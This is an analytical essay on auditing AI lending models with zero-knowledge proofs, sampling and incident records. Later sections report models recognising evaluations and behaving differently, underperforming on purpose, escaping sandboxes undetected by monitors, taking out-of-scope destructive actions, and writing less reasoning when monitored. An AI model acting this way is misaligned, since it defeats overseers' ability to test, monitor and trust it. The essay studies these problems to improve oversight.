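For very small models, a proof can cover more than individual inputs. Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, let a lender prove that its decision on an application does not depend on a sensitive feature such as gender, even if the rest of the application changes slightly. Let $x^*$ be the borrower's application, and let $x_{\setminus S}$ be any application $x$ with the sensitive features removed. The certificate is a distance $\epsilon$ for which

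$$\lVert x_{\setminus S} - x^*_{\setminus S} \rVert_2 \le \epsilon \ \implies\ f(x) = f(x^*).$$

This is a worst-case guarantee for every application within that distance.

The method works because these networks divide the space of possible inputs into regions with flat sides, and inside each region the network is a linear formula. The lender starts in the region that contains the borrower's application and moves outwards, crossing the nearest side each time, until it reaches a side where the decision changes. The distance to that side gives $\epsilon$. The lender repeats this for every combination of sensitive features and reports the smallest distance.

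To reduce the computation needed for the proof, FairProof measures the distance to the infinite plane containing a side rather than to the side itself. The plane is never further away than the side, so the certificate cannot overstate the model's fairness, but it can understate it when the plane is nearer.

Yadav and colleagues tested FairProof on three datasets, including one of German loan applications with "foreign worker" as the sensitive feature. A certificate for one applicant took 1.17 minutes on average to produce and filled 43.5 KB. But the networks had only two hidden layers of two to eight units each. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of units, and they say the method may not be practical for very large models. They suggest checking only the last few layers of such models, but have not tried it.

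Luck and colleagues point out that a certificate also covers only the area around one real application, so it gives no assurance before the lender starts serving customers. It shows that the decision is consistent, but not that it is right. A model that refuses everybody would always pass, because its decision never changes.

Language models are far too large for this approach, and it is unclear what a small distance between two texts would mean. An auditor can still check every variation on a short list. If the lender's country has 50 districts, the lender could run the borrower's application once for each district and prove that the decision stays the same. At FlashProve's speed, this would take one chip about eight minutes. Combining the 50 districts with 50 first names would take six and a half hours, so the list has to stay short.

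### Auditing real decisions

An auditor can avoid the gap between invented and real applicants by checking the lender's actual decisions. Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, designed a system that does this for group fairness. It compares how often two groups get a favourable decision and requires the gap to stay below a public threshold $\theta$. The procedure has three phases:

1. The lender commits to its model and proves that the gap is below $\theta$ on a dataset of the lender's choice.
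2. Each customer signs their application, and the lender signs its decision. The customer sends the auditor a hash of both, which keeps the details private.
3. The lender proves that the gap across all the recorded decisions is below $\theta$. For $\nu$ randomly chosen decisions from each group, it also proves that the committed model made them and that the records match the customers' hashes.

The random checks make it hard to falsify the result. Suppose the lender changes decisions or records so that the measured gap differs from the honest one by $\epsilon$. In at least one group, it must have tampered with a share of at least $\epsilon/2$ of the records. Each check in that group therefore has at least that chance of hitting a false record, and the auditor catches the lender with probability

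$$p_{\text{catch}} \ge 1 - \left(1 - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\right)^{\nu}.$$

Franzese and colleagues recommend 3,800 checks per group, or 7,600 in total. With that many checks, a lender that shifts the gap by one percentage point has about a 5 in a billion chance of escaping detection, and one that shifts it by a quarter of a point has a 0.9% chance. These probabilities do not depend on how many decisions the lender has made, so the amount of checking per decision falls as the number of customers grows.

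The table compares OATH with proving every answer separately. The OATH figures assume a million decisions, and those for the three larger networks are estimates.

| Weights in the network | Proof for every answer, customer waits | OATH, customer waits | OATH, later audit time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 236 s (FairProof) | 0.23 s | 0.006 s |
| 62,000 | 5.9 s | 0.23 s | 0.12 s |
| 23.5 million | 333 s | 0.23 s | 6.1 s |
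| 42.5 million | 535 s | 0.23 s | 9.7 s |

For the largest network, auditing a million decisions would take about 112 days of computing, compared with 17 years for separate proofs. Later work has sped up proofs for simple models. *FairZK* (2025) reports proofs for logistic regression, a basic statistical classifier, that are 96 to 161 times faster than OATH's when both use the same proof system.

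OATH works with any model that produces a score and compares it with a cut-off, provided that another system can prove individual answers. A language model that decides loans could qualify, with its probability of answering "approve" as the score. Proving 7,600 such answers at FlashProve's speed would take about 20 hours on one chip, and OATH's other checks would add to that time. FlashProve would also need changes, because it proves which token ranks highest, not the score. Franzese and colleagues do not consider models that write free text, such as refusal letters.

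These audits also depend on the lender, the auditor and the customers not colluding, and on nobody being able to invent customers. Otherwise a lender could fill the record with fake applicants from the disadvantaged group and approve them all. Even an honest record reveals unfairness only after real people have received the decisions. A lender can also treat both groups badly, or mistreat people from one district within each group, and still show only a small gap between the groups.

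### Repeated fresh tests

Repeated sampling is the easiest way to widen coverage for large models. The auditor draws new test cases every month, and the provider runs them through the committed model using the proof system or enclave it already has.

If the auditor checks 10,000 new letters from the lender's model each month for a year and finds no leaks, the auditor has 120,000 clean letters and the bound on the leak rate falls from 0.03% to 0.0025%. At a million conversations a day, that bound would still allow 25 failures a day. The count also has to restart whenever the lender changes the model, unless good evidence shows that the change does not affect leaks. Without that evidence, a provider that updates its model every month would never get below 0.03%.

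New samples can also reflect changes in who applies. If more self-employed people start to apply, the auditor can include them in next month's test. But frequent testing makes an honest lender more likely to fail by bad luck. A lender whose true refusal rate is 0.7% would rarely fail any one loan test, but its chance of failing at least one of twelve could be nearly 5%. The auditor should decide beforehand whether to respond to one failure by withdrawing the certificate or by running a larger test.

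Real applications are a better source than invented ones if customers agree to their use. But the sample would still leave out people who never applied because they expected a refusal.

### Who chooses the test

A lender that chooses its own test can pick one it expects to pass, while a consumer organisation might prefer one that makes lenders look bad. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report produced by the British defence think tank RUSI with support from Google, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) note that even well-meaning AI developers may have blind spots, because they work fast and under commercial pressure. Outside evaluators can help, but many specialise. Apollo Research, for instance, looks for models that covertly pursue their own aims, while Irregular concentrates on cybersecurity. A developer that chooses its evaluator may therefore also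 be choosing what gets tested.

According to Hurel and colleagues, the industry's Frontier Model Forum sees three purposes for outside assessments: confirming that a developer's own tests are sound, applying independent methods, and adding to the developer's capacity. An evaluator that only confirms the developer's tests is unlikely to find a harm those tests left out.

South and colleagues would also let others, such as a user or a civil liberties group that suspects a bias, supply new test sets. The provider would run them on the model it has already committed to. This would be a good way to investigate the interest rates in the loan example. But it costs as much as the original audit, and South and colleagues expect the challenger to need a reward for taking on the expense. A lender that is free to refuse tests would probably refuse the most awkward ones, so a regulator may have to decide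 which ones it must accept.

#### Criticising a secret test

Outsiders find it harder to notice what is missing from a secret test. Even the spot checks that Rajore and colleagues propose may not reveal that a whole group of applicants is absent.

South and colleagues suggest that the owner of a hidden dataset could prove facts about it in separate zero-knowledge proofs that contain the dataset's hash. For example, the consumer organisation could prove that at least 500 of its 10,000 applications come from self-employed people without revealing any of the applications. These proofs can only address gaps in the dataset that a critic thinks to ask about.

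Critics could examine the test more closely if the organisation published its scoring code, its instructions for writing applications and the intended mix of applicants. The lender would learn something about the test from these, but not which applications to memorise. The organisation can also publish each set of applications after retiring it. Outsiders could then check last month's test for missing groups and wrong answers before deciding whether to trust this month's. Hurel and colleagues report that those involved do not always share even their evaluation methods with one another.

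## What a bound audit shows about intent

Suppose a borrower's agent receives a certificate for a lender's agent. The lender committed to its agent before anyone drew the test, the test applicants were varied, and the agent that passed is the one now asking for the borrower's financial records. This is a bound audit, meaning an audit tied to the system that answers, and it gives good reason to expect few unjustified refusals. The borrower may also want to know whether the lender is trying to treat people fairly, because a lender that is trying will probably behave well in situations nobody tested.

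The lender's managers and its model may have different aims. Well-meaning managers can train a model on old decisions and end up with one that turns away people from the northern district. Managers who want to keep northerners out can instruct an obedient model to do so in its hidden prompt. Ill intent need not involve malice. In an example from Luck and colleagues, the auditor wants a fair model while the provider cares more about accuracy. For the loan test, ill intent would be any hidden aim that leads the lender to refuse people who meet the criteria.

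### What it means to intend something

Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), a standard philosophical account, treats an intention as a commitment to a plan. Someone who intends a result looks for ways to bring it about, rules out options that would get in the way, and tries again if the first attempt fails. People don't do these things for a result they merely expect. Suppose the lender closes its northern branch only to save rent, knowing that fewer northerners will then apply. If just as many apply online, it has no reason to do anything more, whereas a lender that wanted to be rid of northerners would look for another way to put them off.

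For a company, the relevant plans are those its managers have adopted. The evidence for them is in memos, budgets and instructions, which the loan test doesn't cover.

Whether a language model has plans in this sense is disputed. Formal accounts avoid the dispute by asking only which outcomes make one choice better than another for the agent. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed such a definition in 2018, and Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues developed it for AI agents in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024). In a version simplified to a single outcome, an agent that does $a$ instead of $a'$ intends the outcome $O$ if

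$$EU(a) > EU(a') \quad \text{and} \quad EU(a' \text{ with } O \text{ guaranteed}) \ge EU(a),$$

where $EU$ is the value the agent expects from a choice, given its own beliefs. In other words, the agent would lose its reason for doing $a$ if $O$ were going to happen anyway.

Suppose the lender's agent refuses a northerner. Refusing is worth 0 to it and approving is worth −2, because it expects the borrower to default. If a bank guaranteed the loan, so that the lender could not lose money, approving would be worth 3 and the agent would approve, so it refused in order to avoid a loss. If approving were still worth −1 with the guarantee, the agent would still refuse, and avoiding a loss would not be its whole aim.

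Nobody can read these values directly from a hidden model, but Ward and colleagues show that behaviour can also reveal intentions. An auditor could submit every application twice, once with a bank guarantee and once without, and count how many refusals turn into approvals. A computer can evaluate that count, so the count could serve as a pass condition. However, a model that detects the test could give whatever pair of answers looks innocent.

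Intent also differs from following a stated policy. The lender may apply its published criteria because it believes in them, or only because an auditor is checking. A well-meaning lender may break its policy because of a bug.

Intent is also different from a disposition, which is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. Salt has a disposition to dissolve in water but has no intent. The loan test measures a disposition, which is how often the model refuses people like the invented applicants. Knowing the model's aims would help predict its behavior under other conditions. A model that approves people because they meet the criteria should keep approving them after the audit, while one that approves them in order to pass may stop once it is confident that nobody is testing it.

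### The argument that binding helps

The argument in favour of binding has four premises:

1. A provider with ill intent can pass an audit by having a better model take the test.
2. A bound audit removes this option.
3. Evidence about one fixed system accumulates.
4. A provider that commits before the test exists takes a risk, which it would avoid if it expected to fail.

If these are true, a pass in a bound audit is better evidence of good intent than a pass in an unbound one.

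Much model swapping is probably an attempt to save money, but a lender that means to harm somebody can use the same trick.

Binding prevents this only if the commitment covers the weights, the hidden prompt and the rest of the agent. Even then, a business with ill intent can act on it in areas the audit does not cover, such as debt collection.

An advantage of a fixed system is that evidence about it can accumulate. Ten monthly results with the same commitment all describe one model, while results labeled only "the lender's assistant" may describe ten different ones. An incident during real use can be added to the results that share a commitment. How much ten results show together depends on how different the tests are.

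Committing to a model before the test is a real risk for the lender only if failures become public. If the lender can discard a failed attempt and commit to another model, it risks little more than the cost of the test.

### The argument that a proof adds nothing to the test

The opposing argument is that a certificate cannot resolve any uncertainty about the lender's aims that an open test would leave. If the lender let the auditor run the same test on the same model in full view, the auditor would see the number of refusals and every answer. A certificate contains that number and at most the same answers.

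Information theory has a name for this, the data-processing inequality. Let $A$ be the aims in question, $T$ everything that an honest open run would show, and $C$ the certificate. If the aims can affect the certificate only by way of $T$, then

$$I(A;C) \le I(A;T),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

An attack by Luck and colleagues illustrates this limit. The provider forges training data so that a model trained on it passes the audit but behaves badly elsewhere. The provider never swaps the model or tampers with the training process. Luck and colleagues applied a standard statistical test for whether the training data and audit data came from the same source, and it did not expose the forgery. Running the audit openly would have misled the auditor just as badly as a cryptographic proof that the model passed.

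The inequality does not cover the lender's decision to enter the audit, because the lender's aims can affect that decision directly. The decision can therefore be evidence of those aims, but this evidence does not come from the cryptography, since agreeing to an open run would be at least as good a sign. The cryptography makes it practical for lenders to agree to an audit, because few would risk their weights to show good faith.

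### A thousand lenders

To compare the two arguments, we can imagine 1,000 lenders, of whom 100 have ill intent and 900 mean well. Of the well-intentioned lenders, 95% (855) pass the loan test, and the rest fail through bugs or bad luck.

Suppose that 30 of the 100 ill-intentioned lenders have models that would pass anyway, for instance because they do their harm in ways the test doesn't measure. Another 60 pass by having a better model take the test, so 90 pass altogether. A borrower who sees a pass then knows that the lender is one of 945, of whom 90 have ill intent. The chance of ill intent is

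$$\frac{90}{90 + 855} \approx 9.5\%,$$

barely below the 10% the borrower started with. In a bound audit the 60 cannot swap models, so only 30 pass, and the chance falls to $30/885$, or about 3.4%.

Now suppose the ill-intentioned lenders' models detect the test and behave well until it ends, so that 95 of them pass without any swap. Even though the audit is bound, a pass leaves the chance that a lender is ill-intentioned at $95/950$, or 10%.

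| Audit | Ill-intentioned lenders that pass | Chance of ill intent after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbound | 90% | 9.5% | 18% |
| Bound | 30% | 3.4% | 61% |
| Bound, but the models recognise the test | 95% | 10% | 10% |

The two arguments are compatible. In the example where models don't recognise the test, an honest open run would reduce the chance of ill intent from 10% to 3.4%, and no proof of the same test could reduce it further. An unbound pass reduces it only to 9.5%, because swapping hides most of what the test could show. Binding the audit lowers it to 3.4%. When models recognise the test, even an open run would leave the chance at 10%, so binding can't reduce it either.

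A failure in the bound audit is much more informative than a pass, since it raises the chance of ill intent from 10% to 61%. But 45 of the 115 lenders that fail mean well, so a regulator should investigate before accusing anyone.

A second pass adds much evidence of good intent only if ill-intentioned lenders that passed the first test could well fail the second. If each ill-intentioned lender had an independent 30% chance of passing a second bound test, only nine would pass both, along with about 812 well-intentioned lenders, and the chance that a lender passing both had ill intent would drop to 1.1%. But if the same 30 ill-intentioned lenders passed every time because the test never measures what they do wrong, the borrower would learn almost nothing from the second pass. Testing more applications of the same kind mostly repeats the first result. A test of interest rates or refusal letters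 might catch some of those 30.

The risk of committing first can be put in numbers as well. Let $G$ be what a certificate is worth to a lender and $L$ the cost of a public failure. A lender that passes with probability $p$ gains on average from entering only if

$$pG > (1-p)L.$$

If $L$ equals $G$, a lender with a 95% chance of passing expects to gain $0.9G$, while one with a 30% chance expects to lose $0.4G$ and should stay away. Entering the audit would then be a sign of good intent. Lenders must roughly know their chances for this to work, but they can estimate them by rehearsing the test on their own applications. Entering would no longer be a sign of good intent if ill-intentioned lenders also expected to pass 95% of the time. Staying away is only weak evidence of ill intent, because an honest lender may find the audit too expensive.

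### How often models recognise a test

Much therefore depends on whether current models can tell that somebody is testing them. Researchers usually call this test recognition "evaluation awareness".

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it, according to the same report. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told about a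 monitor.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without concluding that it is, and neither thought has to affect what it does. Anthropic tried to measure the effect on the model's choices more directly. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method from the system card for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of automated behavioural audits, and a judge model scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect awareness of a test with a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

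The 43% and the 96% come from different tests, so the gap between them doesn't measure how often Mythos 5.2 noticed a test and ignored it. As cheema points out, the system card also gives hardly any estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or even in which direction. The model might have been more careful in those transcripts, or it might have taken a shortcut because it thought nothing was at stake.

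This makes good results hard to interpret. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox that the model was not supposed to leave. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Such a large drop probably reflects some real improvement. But Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

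The same doubt applies to earlier models. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants inside an AI company, and tested whether they would try to sabotage safety research and whether they could tell such scenarios from real use. In later tests of this kind, AISI found no spontaneous sabotage by Mythos Preview or Opus 4.7. But all the models it tested could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked, and AISI could not rule out that they had behaved differently because they recognised the test. Early versions of Opus 4.6 recognised tests so often that Apollo Research did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*.

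#### Recognising a test is not a sign of bad aims

A capable model may recognise a test whatever its aims are, for example because an applicant's address does not exist or the payslips are suspiciously tidy. If well-intentioned and ill-intentioned models both recognise a test 96% of the time, an auditor cannot use recognition to tell them apart.

Anthropic's published principles for Claude explicitly allow it to point out a suspected test, but ask it to "behave as if the consequences may be real". Cheema uses the term evaluation invariance for the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. Even if an invariant model recognised every test, its results would still be a good guide to its behaviour in use.

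If a model recognises that it is being tested, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of good aims, because a model with bad aims would also have a reason to behave well. Bad behaviour by a model that suspects a test is harder to interpret, because it may come from bad aims or from a belief that the people in the scenario are invented.

### Putting the model's internals into the pass condition

One reply is to repeat the loan test while steering the model so that it does not recognise the test, and to require a pass both times. In the thousand-lender example, suppose steering works on half of the ill-intentioned lenders' models, which then pass only 30% of the time. About 62 of the 100 would pass instead of 95, and a pass would reduce the chance of ill intent from 10% to 6.8%. The gain is useful but much smaller than if steering worked on every model.

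Readings of a model's internal signals can also be better evidence of intent than a count of its refusals. Anthropic reported that its earlier model Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This suggests that the model knew it was crossing a line, but not that it aimed to. Under the formal definition, whether it aimed to depends on whether it would have acted differently if the user's goal had been certain to be met anyway. An auditor could test this by running the model with and without that certainty and reading the same internal signals in both cases.

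A provider can prepare for an internal test as well as for an external one. If the provider knows which signal the auditor will read, it can train the model until the signal disappears, and the model may still recognise tests in some other way. The auditor should therefore choose the signal after the provider has committed to a model. Even then, a certificate proves only that the calculation gave a certain number. Researchers must establish separately whether that number tracks test recognition or an aim.

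Apollo Research points out that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already calls for developers to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for example by underperforming on purpose, and to leave a safety margin for what their assessments may have missed. For the loan test, a margin could mean allowing 50 refusals instead of 100. That helps if the model can identify only some of the test applications, but not if it can identify them all.

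### Tests that look like real use

An auditor can also make the test so realistic that the model cannot tell it from ordinary work. AISI built a tool on top of Petri, Anthropic's open-source framework for alignment tests, that simulates a coding agent working inside an AI company. Models considered the possibility of a test substantially less often in this environment than with Petri alone.

How often a model suspects a test matters less than whether it suspects real use equally often. Suppose a model wrongly refuses qualified people at a rate $m$, but only when it does not suspect a test. If it suspects a share $a$ of the test cases and a share $b$ of the real ones, then

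$$\frac{\text{bad refusals in use}}{\text{bad refusals in the test}} = \frac{(1-b)\,m}{(1-a)\,m} = \frac{1-b}{1-a}.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 96%, the ratio is 1 and the test gives the right answer, however suspicious the model is. If $a$ is 96% and $b$ is 20%, the ratio is 20, so a model with 40 refusals in the loan test (0.4%) would wrongly refuse 8% of real applicants. The 96% figure for Mythos 5.2 would therefore be far more useful with the same measurement from its ordinary work.

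If an ill-intentioned model could not distinguish tests from real use, it would have to either act on its aims and risk failing the audit, or behave well everywhere, which would satisfy the borrower. Loan applications are relatively easy to make realistic, because the auditor can use real ones with the applicants' consent. It is much harder to fake a year's work inside a company or a chance to do serious damage. A model could also behave well until something happens that no test can imitate, such as a news event after the audit.

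### Incident records

A system in real use has no test to recognise, so a record of its behaviour there could reveal aims that tests miss. The record should name the commitment as well as the product. In August 2026, AISI reported on a cybersecurity exercise in which it had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. This is serious evidence against Mythos 5, but weaker evidence about Mythos 5.2, which behaved very differently in the sandbox tests. A record that named only "Claude" would mix the two.

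A commitment to the weights alone could be too broad for this purpose. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products use the same underlying model, but that Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. An incident with Mythos might be impossible with Fable, so the record should also identify the safeguards.

To judge a model's intent in an incident, an investigator needs the transcript and some idea of what the model believed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real outside organisations. All four happened during exercises in which the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A model that believed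 what it had been told broke into a real company without intending to.

Records can also be incomplete. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that included the fourth case. A second search covered about 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and found no other case as severe. The second search was thorough, but Anthropic was checking its own models using its own files.

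Automatic monitors also miss things. In an AISI experiment reported by 凤凰网科技, the monitor could see a model's actions but not its reasoning. Of the escapes Mythos 5.2 attempted from the weakest simulated sandbox, 45% succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of all runs, and the monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. If the lender's incident record depended on a monitor like this, a clean record would be weak evidence about a model that was trying to hide something.

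### The provider's own aims

These replies mostly concern the model's aims, whereas evidence about the provider's aims has to come largely from how the company handles the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version shortly before release is not enough, partly because some of the most severe risks can arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Many risks also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitors cover every use and how it responds to worrying behaviour. Apollo Research therefore wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

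Such evaluators could see how the lender reacts when it finds unjustified refusals among northerners. If it retrains the model and checks that the refusals have stopped, it is probably trying to avoid them. If its managers ask only whether the auditor is likely to notice, they probably have a different aim, even if the next model passes the test.
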